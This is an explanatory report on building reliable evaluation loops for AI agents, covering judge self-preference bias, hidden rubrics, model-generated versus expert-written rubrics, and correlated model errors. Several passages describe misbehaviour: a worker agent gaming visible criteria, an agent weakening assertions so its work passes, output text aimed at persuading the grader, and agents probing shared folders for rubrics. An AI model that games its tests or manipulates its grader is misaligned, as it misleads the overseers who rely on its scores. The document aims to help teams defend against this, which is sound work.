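The same selection scored 0.43 points higher on average when labeled "own" than when labeled "other". Its true origin had no measurable effect. That difference exceeds the 0.25 points that the researchers allowed between selections of equal quality, so the label could easily decide a close comparison.

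All ten judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own. Compared with its blind scores, Claude Opus 4.7 added about 0.28 points to work labelled as its own and left other work almost unchanged. GPT-5.5 left work labelled as its own almost unchanged and took 0.34 points off the rest. Six of the ten judges both raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered scores for the rest. A team that corrected for one judge's bias would need to recalculate the correction if it changed judges.

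Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals written by the models, after another model had rewritten them all in a similar style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points. It also raised the scores for novelty and excitement, but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.12. Since the bias can raise or lower a score depending on the criterion, subtracting a fixed amount from every score wouldn't remove it.

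The labels in both experiments named an author, so the results don't show how labels such as "old version" and "new version" would affect a judge. Those labels are still worth hiding, because it takes little work and a judge that knows which version is meant to be an improvement has an obvious reason to favour it. The researchers also didn't check their scoring criteria against human judgments, so the scores show that labels change a judge's verdict but not which verdict a person would have given.

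Removing the label leaves other clues about the author. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the most similar ones identified the model behind it 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, even though the models had written no text. In ordinary text, word choice offers more clues. Mahbub and Feng separately asked their judges which of two answers they had written. When a judge's own answer was wrong, the judge was much more likely to prefer that answer if it had identified that answer as its own (a correlation of 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match).

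The researchers then tried to disguise who wrote the judge's own answer by having another model replace two of its words with synonyms. This helped a little. When their own answer was wrong and the other model's was correct, four additional judges picked the correct answer three to seven percentage points more often, but three of the four still picked their own about two-thirds of the time. The improvement doesn't seem to come from making the answer worse, because 30 people who compared 500 original and altered answers found no difference in quality.

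Disguising the author can also reduce accuracy when the judge is right to prefer its own answer. Across all cases, accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for three. The largest drop was 2.8%, for DeepSeek-V3. A team that wants to disguise outputs should therefore test the effect on the judge it uses.

### Withholding the criteria and test items from the worker

A worker that can see the criteria may satisfy them without doing the job, which may partly explain BuidlGuidl's perfect scores. For example, if an email assistant can see that the deadline check looks for the words "14 March", it can add them at the bottom of any draft.

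Outcomes does the opposite and gives the worker the rubric from the start. Anthropic argues that agents do their best work when they know what a good result looks like. Giving the worker every requirement makes sense if a law firm wants one good contract. But if the email company wants to know whether its skill will help users who never write a rubric, showing the worker the rubric spoils the test, because the skill is supposed to supply the knowledge of what a good result looks like.

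Withholding criteria can also be unfair to the worker. If drafts must stay under 150 words but neither the skill nor the user says so, a worker that writes 170 words hasn't done anything wrong. A requirement that the worker is supposed to know belongs in the skill or the request. The team should hide the expected answers, the test items it plans to use for the final decision, and how it checks the requirement.

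Feedback reveals the criteria even if the worker never sees the rubric. In Outcomes, the grader's explanation summarises which criteria passed or failed, so a worker could learn most of a hidden rubric from a single round. Vaguer feedback, such as "the draft leaves out something important", would reveal less but also be less useful. Anthropic also lets a developer start a second outcome in the same session, which keeps the history of the first. If the editor tested a second email this way, the worker would start with all the grader's feedback on the first email. She would need a new session for each test, and some requests that she never used for feedback.

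### Stopping the worker from changing the tests or scores

An agent that can edit the tests can pass them by weakening them. Suppose the email company asks a coding agent to improve the skill until every assertion passes, and keeps the assertions in the same folder as the skill. One assertion requires the draft to contain the correct deadline. The agent might decide it's too strict and change it to require any date. It may have a sensible reason, such as the assertion rejecting a correct deadline because it was written as "March 14th". Either way, the score goes up and is no longer comparable with the old one.

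An instruction not to touch the assertions is weak protection, because the agent is also told to make them pass. The worker should be able to read only what it needs and write only to its own output folder. The program that runs the grader should take the assertions from a copy the worker can't reach, and save the scores where the worker can't write. The agent can report a faulty assertion, and someone else can decide whether to change it and rerun both versions.

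Transcripts need the same protection, since the grader or a later investigator may rely on them. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends keeping records of agents' activity in tamper-proof storage, such as storage where files can't be changed once written. The recommendation is partly meant to guard against accidental edits.

A worker that can't edit the scores can still influence the grader through its output. If its report ends with "all figures verified against the source", the grader may accept that claim without checking. A file could also contain a sentence addressed to the grader. Anthropic tells the skill-creator grader to check the worker's claims, which helps, but this safeguard depends on the grader following the instruction every time.

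### Leaks through file names and shared folders

A separate context window controls what an agent sees when it starts, but an agent with tools can find more. If the comparator opens one draft from a folder called "old_skill" and another from "new_skill", it can tell which is which despite the labels A and B. A document's properties or a version number in the footer may also reveal this. A short script can copy the outputs into folders with neutral names, assign A and B at random for each pair, and keep the key where the comparator can't read it.

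The change under test can also reveal which version is new. The email company rewrote its skill to produce shorter drafts, so anyone who knows that can guess the shorter draft is the new one. A script can't hide the difference in length without changing the drafts, but the team can avoid telling the comparator what the change was. Although the comparator will still see that one draft is shorter, the length won't reveal which draft the team expects to be better.

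Shared folders cause a similar problem between other agents in the loop. In Anthropic's service, a lead agent can give parts of a job to specialist agents, which Anthropic says work in parallel on a shared filesystem. This suits a joint investigation, where all the agents need the same logs. In an evaluation loop, though, a worker might find the rubric or the grades from the previous round, and a grader might find the worker's notes. This could happen without either agent trying to cheat, because many agents list the files in a folder before starting work.

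A team can check for such leaks by asking an agent to look for them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a demanding version of this test, in which teams of the company's strongest models try to communicate with agents they are meant to be isolated from. For the email company, it might be enough to give an agent the worker's permissions and ask it to find the rubric.

### Separate contexts and the same model

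Even if nothing leaks, the worker and the grader may make the same mistake. One of the editor's test requests was for a reply to a thread with three conflicting dates. Suppose the worker takes the second date as the deadline, when a later message had moved it to the third. A grader running on the same model may well choose the second date too and give the draft a false pass, even though it reads the thread in a clean context, without the worker's reasoning or any label.

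Mahbub and Feng ran into this problem when they tried to disguise the author more thoroughly by having the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Less thorough disguises had reduced the judge's preference for its own wrong answers, but this one increased it, so style was not the only cause. With no difference in style left, the judge picked the answer it agreed with, which was the one it had given. The researchers attribute the remaining preference to "shared belief" and conclude that it can't be eliminated completely, because that would mean separating a judge's verdict from its view of what is correct.

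The blind stage of the story experiment seems to show the opposite. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores, but this preference disappeared once Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and each judge's severity, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. However, the two studies measured different things. A choice of story ingredients has no correct answer, whereas Mahbub and Feng looked at questions the judge had already answered incorrectly, where it would tend to repeat its mistake whoever wrote the answer. Emails involve both style and fact, so hiding the author may be enough when the grader is judging tone, but it won't help with a date that the model misreads.

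Mahbub and Feng recommend that a model under evaluation should not also serve as the judge, and suggest a majority vote among several judges. They also warn against having a model monitor itself for cheating, because it may not notice when it cheats. In the email example, the simplest fix is for the editor to write down the correct date in advance and give it to the grader. The grader then only has to check whether the draft matches.

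| Barrier | What it secures | What it cannot secure |
|---|---|---|
| A separate context for each test run | The result depends on the skill and the request, rather than on earlier conversations or drafts | Independence from shared memory or files, or from habits that the model brings to every run |
| The grader does not see the worker's reasoning | The worker's explanation cannot talk the grader into accepting a bad output | Detection of shortcuts that leave no trace in the output |
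| Graders in reinforcement learning do not see the chain of thought | Training does not directly reward the model for hiding its intentions | Reasoning that stays readable as models become more capable |
| The judge does not know the version or author | Labels cannot raise or lower the score | Anonymity when style, length or content reveals the source, or a fair verdict when the judge shares the author's mistake |
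| The worker does not see the criteria or test items | The worker cannot write to the test | Secrecy after detailed feedback, or criteria that measure the right things |
| The worker cannot edit the tests, scores or transcripts | Scores from different rounds use the same tests, and the record stays intact | Protection from misleading claims in the output, or from tests that were wrong to begin with |

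## Letting a model write the tests and the rubric

Hiding the criteria from the worker with an information barrier doesn't make the criteria right. In a fully automated loop, a designer agent writes both the test cases and the rubric, and every later step depends on its choices. The grader looks mainly for what the rubric lists, the analyser explains failures in the same terms, and the skill is revised to satisfy the same list. If the designer doesn't think to include the deadline in the rubric, drafts that omit it can pass round after round.

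### Where a designer gets its criteria

A designer given only the task has the least information. For an email refusing a refund, it can use details in the request, such as the order number and the reason for the refusal, and general conventions for such emails, such as politeness. It isn't told that this company's customers have 14 days to appeal, or that support staff spend hours on the phone whenever a draft leaves this out.

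A good example of the finished work can reveal standards that nobody thought to write down. Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, a guide to Anthropic's feature of that name, recommend showing Claude an example known to be good, asking what makes it good, and turning the answer into criteria. They say this reliably works better than writing criteria from scratch, but give no figures. But one example doesn't show which of its features matter. If the editor's best refusal email has three paragraphs and opens with an apology, the designer may require both. The example may also be worse than it looks. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, found that the human-written answers in HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, didn't score highly on HealthBench's own physician-written rubrics.

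Sample outputs show the designer how the worker actually fails. If four of ten drafts omit the appeal deadline, the designer may well add a criterion for it, but it is less likely to notice something missing from all ten. The criteria may also fit those drafts too closely, as with assertions written after the first outputs.

Rubrics that experts wrote for similar tasks can supply the experts' priorities and level of detail. For example, a designer who consults a rubric for late-delivery complaints might remember to check that the draft tells the customer what happens next. But the team needs a stock of such rubrics, the stock won't cover a new kind of request, and some borrowed criteria won't fit the task.

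Test cases depend on the same sources, and gaps are harder to see when one agent writes both the tests and the rubric. If the agent overlooks email threads with conflicting dates, it will write neither a test that contains one nor a criterion for choosing the right date, and the scores won't show that anything is missing.

### RubricBench

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, March 2026) compared criteria written by models with criteria written by people. The benchmark has 1,147 requests, each with two responses and a record of which one people preferred. The researchers took these from existing collections and kept the hard ones. In some, the worse response was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, or had neater formatting or a more confident tone. Others had several requirements, some of them unstated, or a plausible answer that rested on bad reasoning.

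A team of nine experts wrote the reference rubrics. For each request, two people independently drafted criteria without seeing either response, so that the responses couldn't influence them. Each criterion had to be a single yes-or-no question, but it could cover something the user hadn't mentioned, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. A senior reviewer then merged the two drafts, keeping the criteria on which they agreed and removing anything subjective or inessential. Most rubrics had four to six criteria. The team also tried some of the rubrics on other responses to make sure they separated good responses from bad ones.

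Seven models then picked the better response in each pair, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. With no rubric, they were right 39% to 57% of the time. Some did worse than chance because the researchers had chosen pairs in which the worse response often looked better. When each model first wrote its own rubric from the request, accuracy was 47% to 60%. With the human rubrics, it was 73% to 85%. Every model, from the small GPT-4o mini to Gemini 3 Pro, was 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with the human rubrics than with its own.

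More compute didn't help. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many rubrics it generated, up to 32, and two rounds of refining a rubric moved it from 58.0% to 58.6% and then to 58.2%. It reached 75% when given just two criteria picked at random from each human rubric.

These figures alone don't show whether the models wrote bad criteria or applied them badly. To find out, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini and two human annotators judge 100 of the pairs, chosen at random, once with the human rubrics and once with rubrics Gemini wrote.

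| Who judged | Accuracy with human rubrics | Accuracy with Gemini's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemini | 83.0% | 54.0% |

Human graders scored 31 points lower with Gemini's rubrics than with the human-written ones, and Gemini scored 29 points lower. The gap between human graders and Gemini was much smaller, at nine points with the human rubrics and seven with the generated ones. If Gemini's poor grading had been the main problem, people using the generated rubrics should have done much better than Gemini, so most of the fault must lie in the criteria. With 100 pairs, each figure could be off by several points, and 54% is no better than guessing, but a drop of about 30 points is too large to be noise.

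The annotators had to judge by the rubric they were given. An editor at work could ignore a rubric that favoured an obviously bad draft, so she might do better than 61%. A grader in an automated loop is supposed to follow the rubric, so its situation is closer to the annotators'. Gemini with a human-written rubric also did much better than people with a generated one. A team with only a few hours of expert time would probably do better to use them for writing the criteria than for grading.

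Even with good criteria, the models made mistakes. In one case, a human-written rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that response B didn't provide one but still chose B because it explained the problem better. In another case, both responses failed an essential requirement, and the judge picked the one that met four of the five criteria.

### What the generated rubrics missed

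Zhang and colleagues also compared five ways of generating rubrics, criterion by criterion. The best recovered 54% of the human criteria and the worst 26%. Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. The missing human criteria are a more serious problem than the unmatched generated ones, which include sensible additions and slightly vaguer versions of human criteria.

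One user asked, roughly, what 120,000 would grow to in savings over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded a response that asked for the missing rate. The generated rubric checked the arithmetic, so a response that assumed 3% scored higher than the one that asked. Another user wanted a program to convert every possible query from one database language to another. The human rubric required the response to say that this was unrealistic, while the generated one penalised it for being incomplete. In both cases, the model wrote a checklist for carrying out the request as written.

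The gap was widest for requests a model should refuse. One user asked for a detailed, graphic description of a real celebrity's headless body. The human rubric required a brief, respectful refusal. The generated rubric required vivid detail and every action the user had asked for, and had no criterion for whether to answer at all, so the response that complied beat the one that refused. There were only about 80 safety pairs, but on these, judges chose the better response just 25% to 39% of the time with generated rubrics, compared with 89% to 95% with human rubrics.

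The prompt may be part of the cause. One of the main prompts for generating rubrics asked for a checklist of whether a response strictly follows every directive in the request, which does little to encourage a criterion about refusing. But the other methods that Zhang and colleagues tried also stayed below 40% on these pairs. Refusal also depends on policy, which a designer that sees only the request doesn't have. Suppose a user of the email assistant wants to tell a customer that a product is safe, although the company has recalled it. A rubric based on the request alone would check that the draft sounds reassuring.

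The gap is probably larger on the benchmark than in ordinary work, because the researchers selected pairs that would mislead a careless judge. The models they tested are also no longer the newest. An email company whose drafts fail in obvious ways might do reasonably well with a generated rubric. The company would be most at risk when a draft does exactly what the user said and is still wrong.

### Retrieval, refinement and research

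Several methods give the model that writes the tests or rubric more information than the request alone. For each medical question in HealthBench, *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) found 20 similar questions, put their physician-written rubrics in the prompt, and asked a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, to write a rubric for the new question. With these examples, the share of the physicians' criteria that the model missed fell from 56% to 41%, and the share of generated criteria that matched nothing in the physicians' rubric fell from 56% to 42%. The Spearman correlation between scores under the generated rubrics and scores under the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.43 to 0.55. Randomly chosen examples gave 0.47, so a good part of the gain came from using similar questions.

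One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit. Without examples, the model wrote sound but general criteria about urgency and transfer. When given examples, it added criteria about practical preparations for transport and the limits of the setting. Its criteria also became more repetitive. One rewarded an answer for advising a transfer and another penalised it for failing to, so one omission counted twice. Dhole concludes that current models fall short of human rubric design.

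Tkachenko and colleagues instead tested draft criteria on sample outputs. Their pipeline collects responses to the task from a stronger and a weaker model, drafts five rubrics, and calculates an "edge" for each criterion:

edge = pass rate of the stronger model's responses − pass rate of the weaker model's responses

If four of five drafts from the stronger model keep the deadline, and one of three from the weaker model does, the edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. The pipeline starts from the rubric with the highest average edge. It then adds criteria from the other rubrics and from the request, and looks for gaps by writing deliberately poor responses that the rubric might not penalize. A separate reviewer sees the response but not the rubric and lists the defects, and the pipeline adds criteria for any defects the rubric doesn't cover. Finally, it removes criteria that a weak or evasive response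 could satisfy, and those with an edge below −0.10.

The researchers ranked eight models' responses under the generated rubrics and under expert ones. The average correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.36 with first-draft rubrics to 0.43 after two rounds of refinement, compared with 0.39 for the best rival method. This suggests that extra computing can help when the designer checks its criteria against actual responses, which it didn't do in RubricBench. But a correlation of 0.43 leaves a lot of disagreement. Using the edge also means assuming that whatever the stronger model does more often is better. If that model apologises more, "the draft apologises" will get a positive edge whether or not the company wants apologies.

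Rubricon's rubrics picked the preferred response 59.8% of the time on the RubricBench pairs. That figure leaves out pairs with nearly equal scores, so it isn't directly comparable with the original results, but it is far below what judges achieved with human rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the generated rubrics, which they say still saves an enormous amount of time.

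*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results, on questions that financial analysts ask. Experts first write general guidance on evidence, calculations and allocating points, and screen a bank of criteria for 200 common tasks. For each new question, a writer agent researches the correct values and drafts the rubric. A reviewer agent from a different model family reopens every source and recalculates every value. Code enforces the experts' rules, and a person steps in if the process fails. Writing can take up to an hour per question, and review another 50 minutes.

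On three finance benchmarks, FinAutoRubric reproduced 61%, 41% and 81% of the expert criteria, including their expected values, compared with 33%, 33% and 46% for the best simpler method. When Lee and colleagues ignored the values and compared only what each criterion checked, the simpler methods covered 47% to 95% of the expert criteria, and two of them beat FinAutoRubric on all three benchmarks. So the simpler methods often wrote a criterion to check a company's debt ratio, for example, without giving the correct ratio, and such a criterion can't catch a plausible wrong figure.

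The researchers also ran a blind test in which three analysts compared the expert rubric with the generated one for each of 45 questions and chose which they would rather grade with. They preferred the generated rubric in 107 of 135 judgments and the expert one in 21, with seven ties. The analysts worked in-house, and the test wasn't perfectly blind, because the two kinds of rubric allotted points in visibly different ways and an analyst who noticed could tell them apart. The margin is still large, and all three analysts favoured the generated rubrics overall.

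None of these methods overturns the RubricBench result. Rubricon was the only one of the three tested on RubricBench's pairs, and it stayed near 60%. RubricRAG needs rubrics that experts have already written, and FinAutoRubric needs experts' guidance and questions whose answers an agent can look up. The blind test weakens the assumption that human rubrics are always better. Experts make mistakes, and when experts in business disciplines wrote rubrics independently, their rubrics differed too. But the finance experts still chose the standards themselves, stating them once for many questions instead of writing every rubric by hand.

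### The charging brief

The guide by Nowicki and Bhat shows how much a single criterion can matter. In May 2026, they asked an agent for a one-page brief, covering seven topics, on the economics of public fast chargers for electric cars in the United States. The rubric they wrote for the grader was much more specific than the task. Unlike Anthropic's documentation, the guide specifies that each round gets a new grader with the same model and tools as the writer. Using the same model for both can bias the grading, even with a rubric.

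For one of the seven topics, "named-operator economics", the rubric required the net profit or loss from a charging company's most recent 10-K or 10-Q, the annual and quarterly reports that listed US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The brief had to cite the filing itself, not a press release or a news article. The grader also had to open every source, find the quoted words on the page, and check that they supported the claim.

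The first draft covered five of the seven topics well enough. It called demand charges (utility fees for peak power use) a major uncertainty but gave no figure. It also cited a news site for the charging company EVgo's loss. All six quotations were accurate, so a grader that checked only quotations would have passed the draft.

The writer added a demand charge of $20 per kilowatt and cited a document on the SEC's website for EVgo's 2024 loss of $126.7 million. The grader rejected this version too, because the document was EVgo's earnings press release, filed as an exhibit to an 8-K, a form for announcing company news. On the third pass, the writer cited the 10-K, and the grader accepted the brief. The run took just under 13 minutes.

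Nowicki and Bhat note that without the phrase ruling out press releases, the loop would have ended one pass earlier with a worse brief. The loss was $126.7 million in both versions, so the last revision improved only the source. The better source matters to an investor who needs the formal accounts, but perhaps not to someone preparing for a meeting.

A careful rubric written by people had made the grader far more demanding, but it still seems to have missed two faults in its final verdict. The quotation from the 10-K was only a table heading and didn't include the loss, yet the grader marked every quotation as supporting its claim. The rubric also required the company's most recent report, and the grader accepted one for 2024, although by May 2026 a listed company would normally have filed its accounts for 2025.

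Nobody ran the same task with a rubric written by a model. Given only the task, a model might well have written "gives financial figures for at least one named operator", which the first draft would have satisfied. This is plausible because, in the finance results, the simpler methods usually named the right topic but left out the decisive detail.

A model can also write the stricter rule. In FinAutoRubric's rubric for a question about the retailer QVC's debt, the draft required a primary filing for every input. Another agent removed the requirement because the question hadn't asked for one. The charging task hadn't asked for one either, so by the same reasoning an agent would have removed the phrase that made the difference. An agent can't tell whether such a rule belongs in the rubric unless it knows who will use the work and for what.

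### Criteria drift

The people who do know may not be able to say so in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied nine practitioners using EvalGen, a tool in which a model suggests criteria and people grade sample outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade, but grading also changed their criteria. Some wanted new ones after seeing a kind of failure they hadn't expected, and some changed their minds about what an existing one meant. The researchers call this criteria drift. The editor's discovery of the missing deadlines is an example, though nine people are too few to show how common it is.

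Criteria drift complicates RubricBench's method, in which experts deliberately wrote rubrics without seeing the responses. People using those rubrics reached 92% accuracy, which shows that experts can foresee most of what matters for a single, self-contained request. This is harder for an email assistant, because it handles many kinds of requests and each new version can fail in a new way.

A designer agent can also revise its criteria after reading outputs, as Rubricon does, but the practitioners were working out what they wanted as well as finding defects. When an agent reads forty condolence notes and decides that they should be warmer, it is guessing at a preference that the editor might have formed differently, or only after reading the notes herself. If no person reads the outputs, the criteria can still change from round to round, but the changes won't reflect anything a person has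 learned from them.

### Checking a rubric before use

A team can find many of these faults before the rubric grades any real work. First, the editor can damage a good draft in one way at a time, by deleting the deadline, promising a refund, or making a condolence note brisk, and check that the rubric fails each damaged version. She should also try a few good drafts that do something unexpected, such as asking which of three dates is right, because generated rubrics tend to reject them.

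She needs to check the final result as well as the individual criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues give critical, major and minor criteria weights of 5, 3 and 1. Suppose the deadline is the only critical criterion, alongside two major and three minor ones, for a total of 14 points. A draft that fails only on the deadline scores 9 out of 14, or 64%. With equal weights, it would score five out of six, or 83%. If the pass mark is 60%, the draft passes either way. The team can avoid this by making the deadline a condition for passing and having code enforce it, since the judges in RubricBench sometimes detected that an essential requirement was missing but let a good explanation make up for it.

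Next, the editor can check whether each criterion tells good drafts from bad ones. She runs the rubric on some drafts she considers good and some she considers bad, then compares the pass rates, as in Rubricon's edge but with her own judgment in place of the stronger and weaker models. A criterion that bad drafts pass more often than good ones will push the next version in the wrong direction. One that every draft passes won't help her compare versions, but she may want to keep it if it guards against something rare but serious, such as revealing another customer's address. If she has only a few bad drafts, she shouldn't delete a criterion over a small difference in pass rates.

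If no criterion separates two drafts, the grader may make one up. In one RubricBench case, two answers about drinking water met every item on the human rubric, and the judge chose between them on a point the rubric didn't mention. A rule for ties would have prevented this. A grader can also misapply a sound criterion, and the team can measure how often that happens only with outputs that people have judged.

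The hardest problem to spot in a rubric is a missing criterion for an important outcome, because nothing in the rubric points to it. Someone who hasn't read the rubric can list the worst things an email could do to the company or its customers, using past complaints where possible, and then look for a criterion that would catch each one. An agent can help by writing the worst draft it can that still passes every criterion. If the editor reads that draft and wouldn't send it, she adds a criterion and grades both versions again.

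## When a model grades its own work or that of a close relative

The grader often runs on the same model as the worker, as it did for the charging brief. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Researchers need an independent standard of quality to measure this, because a model that writes well is right to prefer its own work fairly often.

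Suppose a grader compares its own email drafts with another model's and prefers its own in 65% of pairs. Experts who read the same pairs prefer the grader's drafts in 58%. The grader's self-preference is the difference, 7 percentage points. Measuring from 50% instead would give 15 points and count a real difference in quality as bias.

The 7 points are a net figure, though. The grader might wrongly choose its own draft in 12 pairs out of 100 and wrongly reject it in 5. A team worried about false passes cares about the 12 wrong choices, and some researchers count only those errors.

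*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of self-preference to two earlier findings. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed that models could recognise their own summaries of news articles and tended to favour them. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri then found that model judges gave higher ratings than people did to low-perplexity text, meaning text that a model can easily predict. A model can usually predict its own writing easily, so it may favour that writing without recognising it as its own.

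### Evidence from recent models

Ansari and colleagues had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, which were shown in random order without the models' names. The researchers measured bias as the difference between the rank a model gave its own answer and the average rank the other seven gave it. If a model ranked its own answer third and the others ranked it fifth on average, the bias is two places.

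All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias (2.94 places) and Qwen 3.8 27B the smallest (0.32). The Qwen model ranked its own answers above only 18.8% of their competitors, so a simple count of wins would have missed its bias. Claude Opus 5 had only the fourth-largest bias (0.97 places), but the other judges already ranked its answers about second on average, so it could hardly have moved them up any further.

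The bias was about the same, 1.26 places, when the judges ranked answers to a sample of 100 questions without criteria. Showing them the models' names reduced it by only 0.09 places, so hiding the names doesn't remove much of this bias. However, physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so Ansari and colleagues measure bias against the other judges' opinions. If Sol noticed a drug interaction that the other seven missed, its better judgment would count as bias.

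Yang and colleagues found more mixed results across 20 models. They paired answers that two outside models had scored as nearly equal, and counted how often each judge picked its own answer regardless of which came first. They then subtracted how often the judge picked a given answer when neither was its own, to remove the effect of any general preference for a certain length or style.

Eight models were biased towards their own answers, nine were biased against them, and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from Meituan, picked its own answer 74% of the time, 31 points above its baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own 19% of the time, 23 points below its baseline of 42%.

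A judge can score near zero without being fair. Llama 3.2 3B did so because it almost never picked the same answer again when the order of the two answers was swapped, whether or not that answer was its own. The order probably determined nearly all its verdicts.

### Explicit criteria don't remove the bias

A precise rubric might seem to leave no room for favouritism. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with requirements that code can check. Twelve models answered prompts with instructions such as "no commas" and wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests. The same models then judged whether each output met each requirement. The researchers took the requirements that outputs had failed and compared two false-pass rates:

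self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own failures / false-pass rate on unrelated models' failures

A judge that passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. On the instruction prompts, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On the programs, most judges clearly favoured themselves. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge of programs, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It could have both a high ratio and few errors because the ratio measures how unevenly a judge's errors fall, not how many it makes.

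Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, where many of the physicians' criteria call for judgment. This time they treated the majority vote of five models as the correct grade. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11. The Llama judges showed no such preference. The bias was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy. It was also stronger on criteria that take points away, as "the draft promises a refund" would in the editor's rubric.

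Judging one criterion at a time, as Anthropic's Outcomes does, produced slightly more self-preference than judging them all at once. Comparing two outputs directly produced much more. The comparator in skill-creator does this, but both of its drafts usually come from the same model, so self-preference should help them about equally. The risk is greater when a draft has to reach a pass mark, or when the company is deciding whether to switch to another company's model.

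### Favouritism or hard questions?

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) argues that most of what earlier researchers measured wasn't favouritism. Researchers look for harmful self-preference in cases where the judge's own answer was wrong or worse. Those tend to be questions that are hard for the judge, so it may be close to guessing when it judges the answers, whoever wrote them.

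Their correction adds a control. They take a question that the judge answered wrongly and a reference model answered correctly, and record how likely the judge is to vote for its own wrong answer. Then they replace that answer with a wrong one from a third model and ask again. Since the judge no longer has an answer of its own to prefer, only the difference counts:

self-preference = chance of voting for its own wrong answer − chance of voting for another model's wrong answer

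In the example of the email thread with three conflicting dates, suppose the judge's own draft has the wrong date, and the judge votes for it over a correct draft 50% of the time. If it votes for another model's wrong draft over a correct one 45% of the time, self-preference accounts for only 5 percentage points. The other 45 come from the judge failing to work out the right date.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared with the substitute answers, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. One of the four studies was Mahbub and Feng's reading test. With the control, two of its three judges were less likely to vote for their own wrong answers than for other models' wrong answers. For the third, Llama 4 Scout, self-preference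 fell from 35 points to 6.5.

The remaining bias varies between experiments. On a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B's favouritism fell from 62% to 19 points and Llama 3.3 70B's from 65% to 23 points, which is still a lot. In other experiments the corrected figure was negative. The 10.4% average seems to include those negative figures, and if so, it understates the bias of the judges that do favour themselves.

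The correction also depends on finding a fair substitute. If the other model's mistake is more obvious than the judge's, the judge will reject it more easily and seem to favour itself. If the mistake is more persuasive, real favouritism won't show up in the result. Roytburg and colleagues tried using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got consistent but less precise results. For open-ended tasks, they relied on other models to decide which answer was better. Most of the judges they tested are now old, including GPT-4 and models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

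The objection applies to some of the newer evidence too. Pombal and colleagues controlled for difficulty by grouping programs according to how accurately all twelve judges had graded them, and GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups. But this grouping measures how hard a program is for judges in general. GPT-5's failures are all on problems where its solution had failed a test, while other models' failures include many on problems that GPT-5 had solved. Some of the 20-fold difference is probably due to GPT-5 not knowing the right solution.

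Ansari and colleagues did not control for this. Yang and colleagues are less exposed to it because they compared answers of similar quality instead of selecting the judge's mistakes.

For the editor, the objection changes the remedy more than the risk. An email with the wrong date is just as harmful whether the grader passed it because it was biased toward its author or because it missed the error. But if the grader missed the error, disguising the author won't help, and a second model will help only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

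### Models that make the same mistakes

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On some benchmarks the rate was 60%, according to Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). Two models guessing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time.

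The overlap was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, so upgrading both the worker and the grader may make their mistakes more alike. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also corrects for accuracy when it measures similarity, but its measure includes agreement on right answers and, where available, the probabilities that models assign to their answers.

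Related models may also favour one another's style. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and score the captions. After adjusting for each judge's severity and each writer's quality, they found that all 12 favoured their own captions. Some related models, such as those in the LLaVA family, also favoured each other's. The researchers suspect that reused components and overlapping training data cause this mutual preference.

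Two models from different companies can be close relatives if one was trained on the other's output. Suppose the email company wants a cheaper assistant, so it has a large model write 10,000 sample drafts, trains a small model on them, and then uses the large model to grade the small one. The small model has learned to write like its grader and may score well for that reason. *Preference Leakage* (2025) names this problem and reports that each judge was clearly biased towards its own student, the model trained on its output. The bias was stronger for smaller students and particularly hard to detect on subjective questions.

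A check for matching model names would miss this. The team would need to know where the worker's training data came from, which is easy if it trained the worker itself and often impossible if it bought the model. It also isn't clear whether a skill has a similar effect. A model that writes the instructions and then grades the results might recognise its own idea of a good email, but the instructions don't change how the worker writes in general.

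### How many judges a panel is worth

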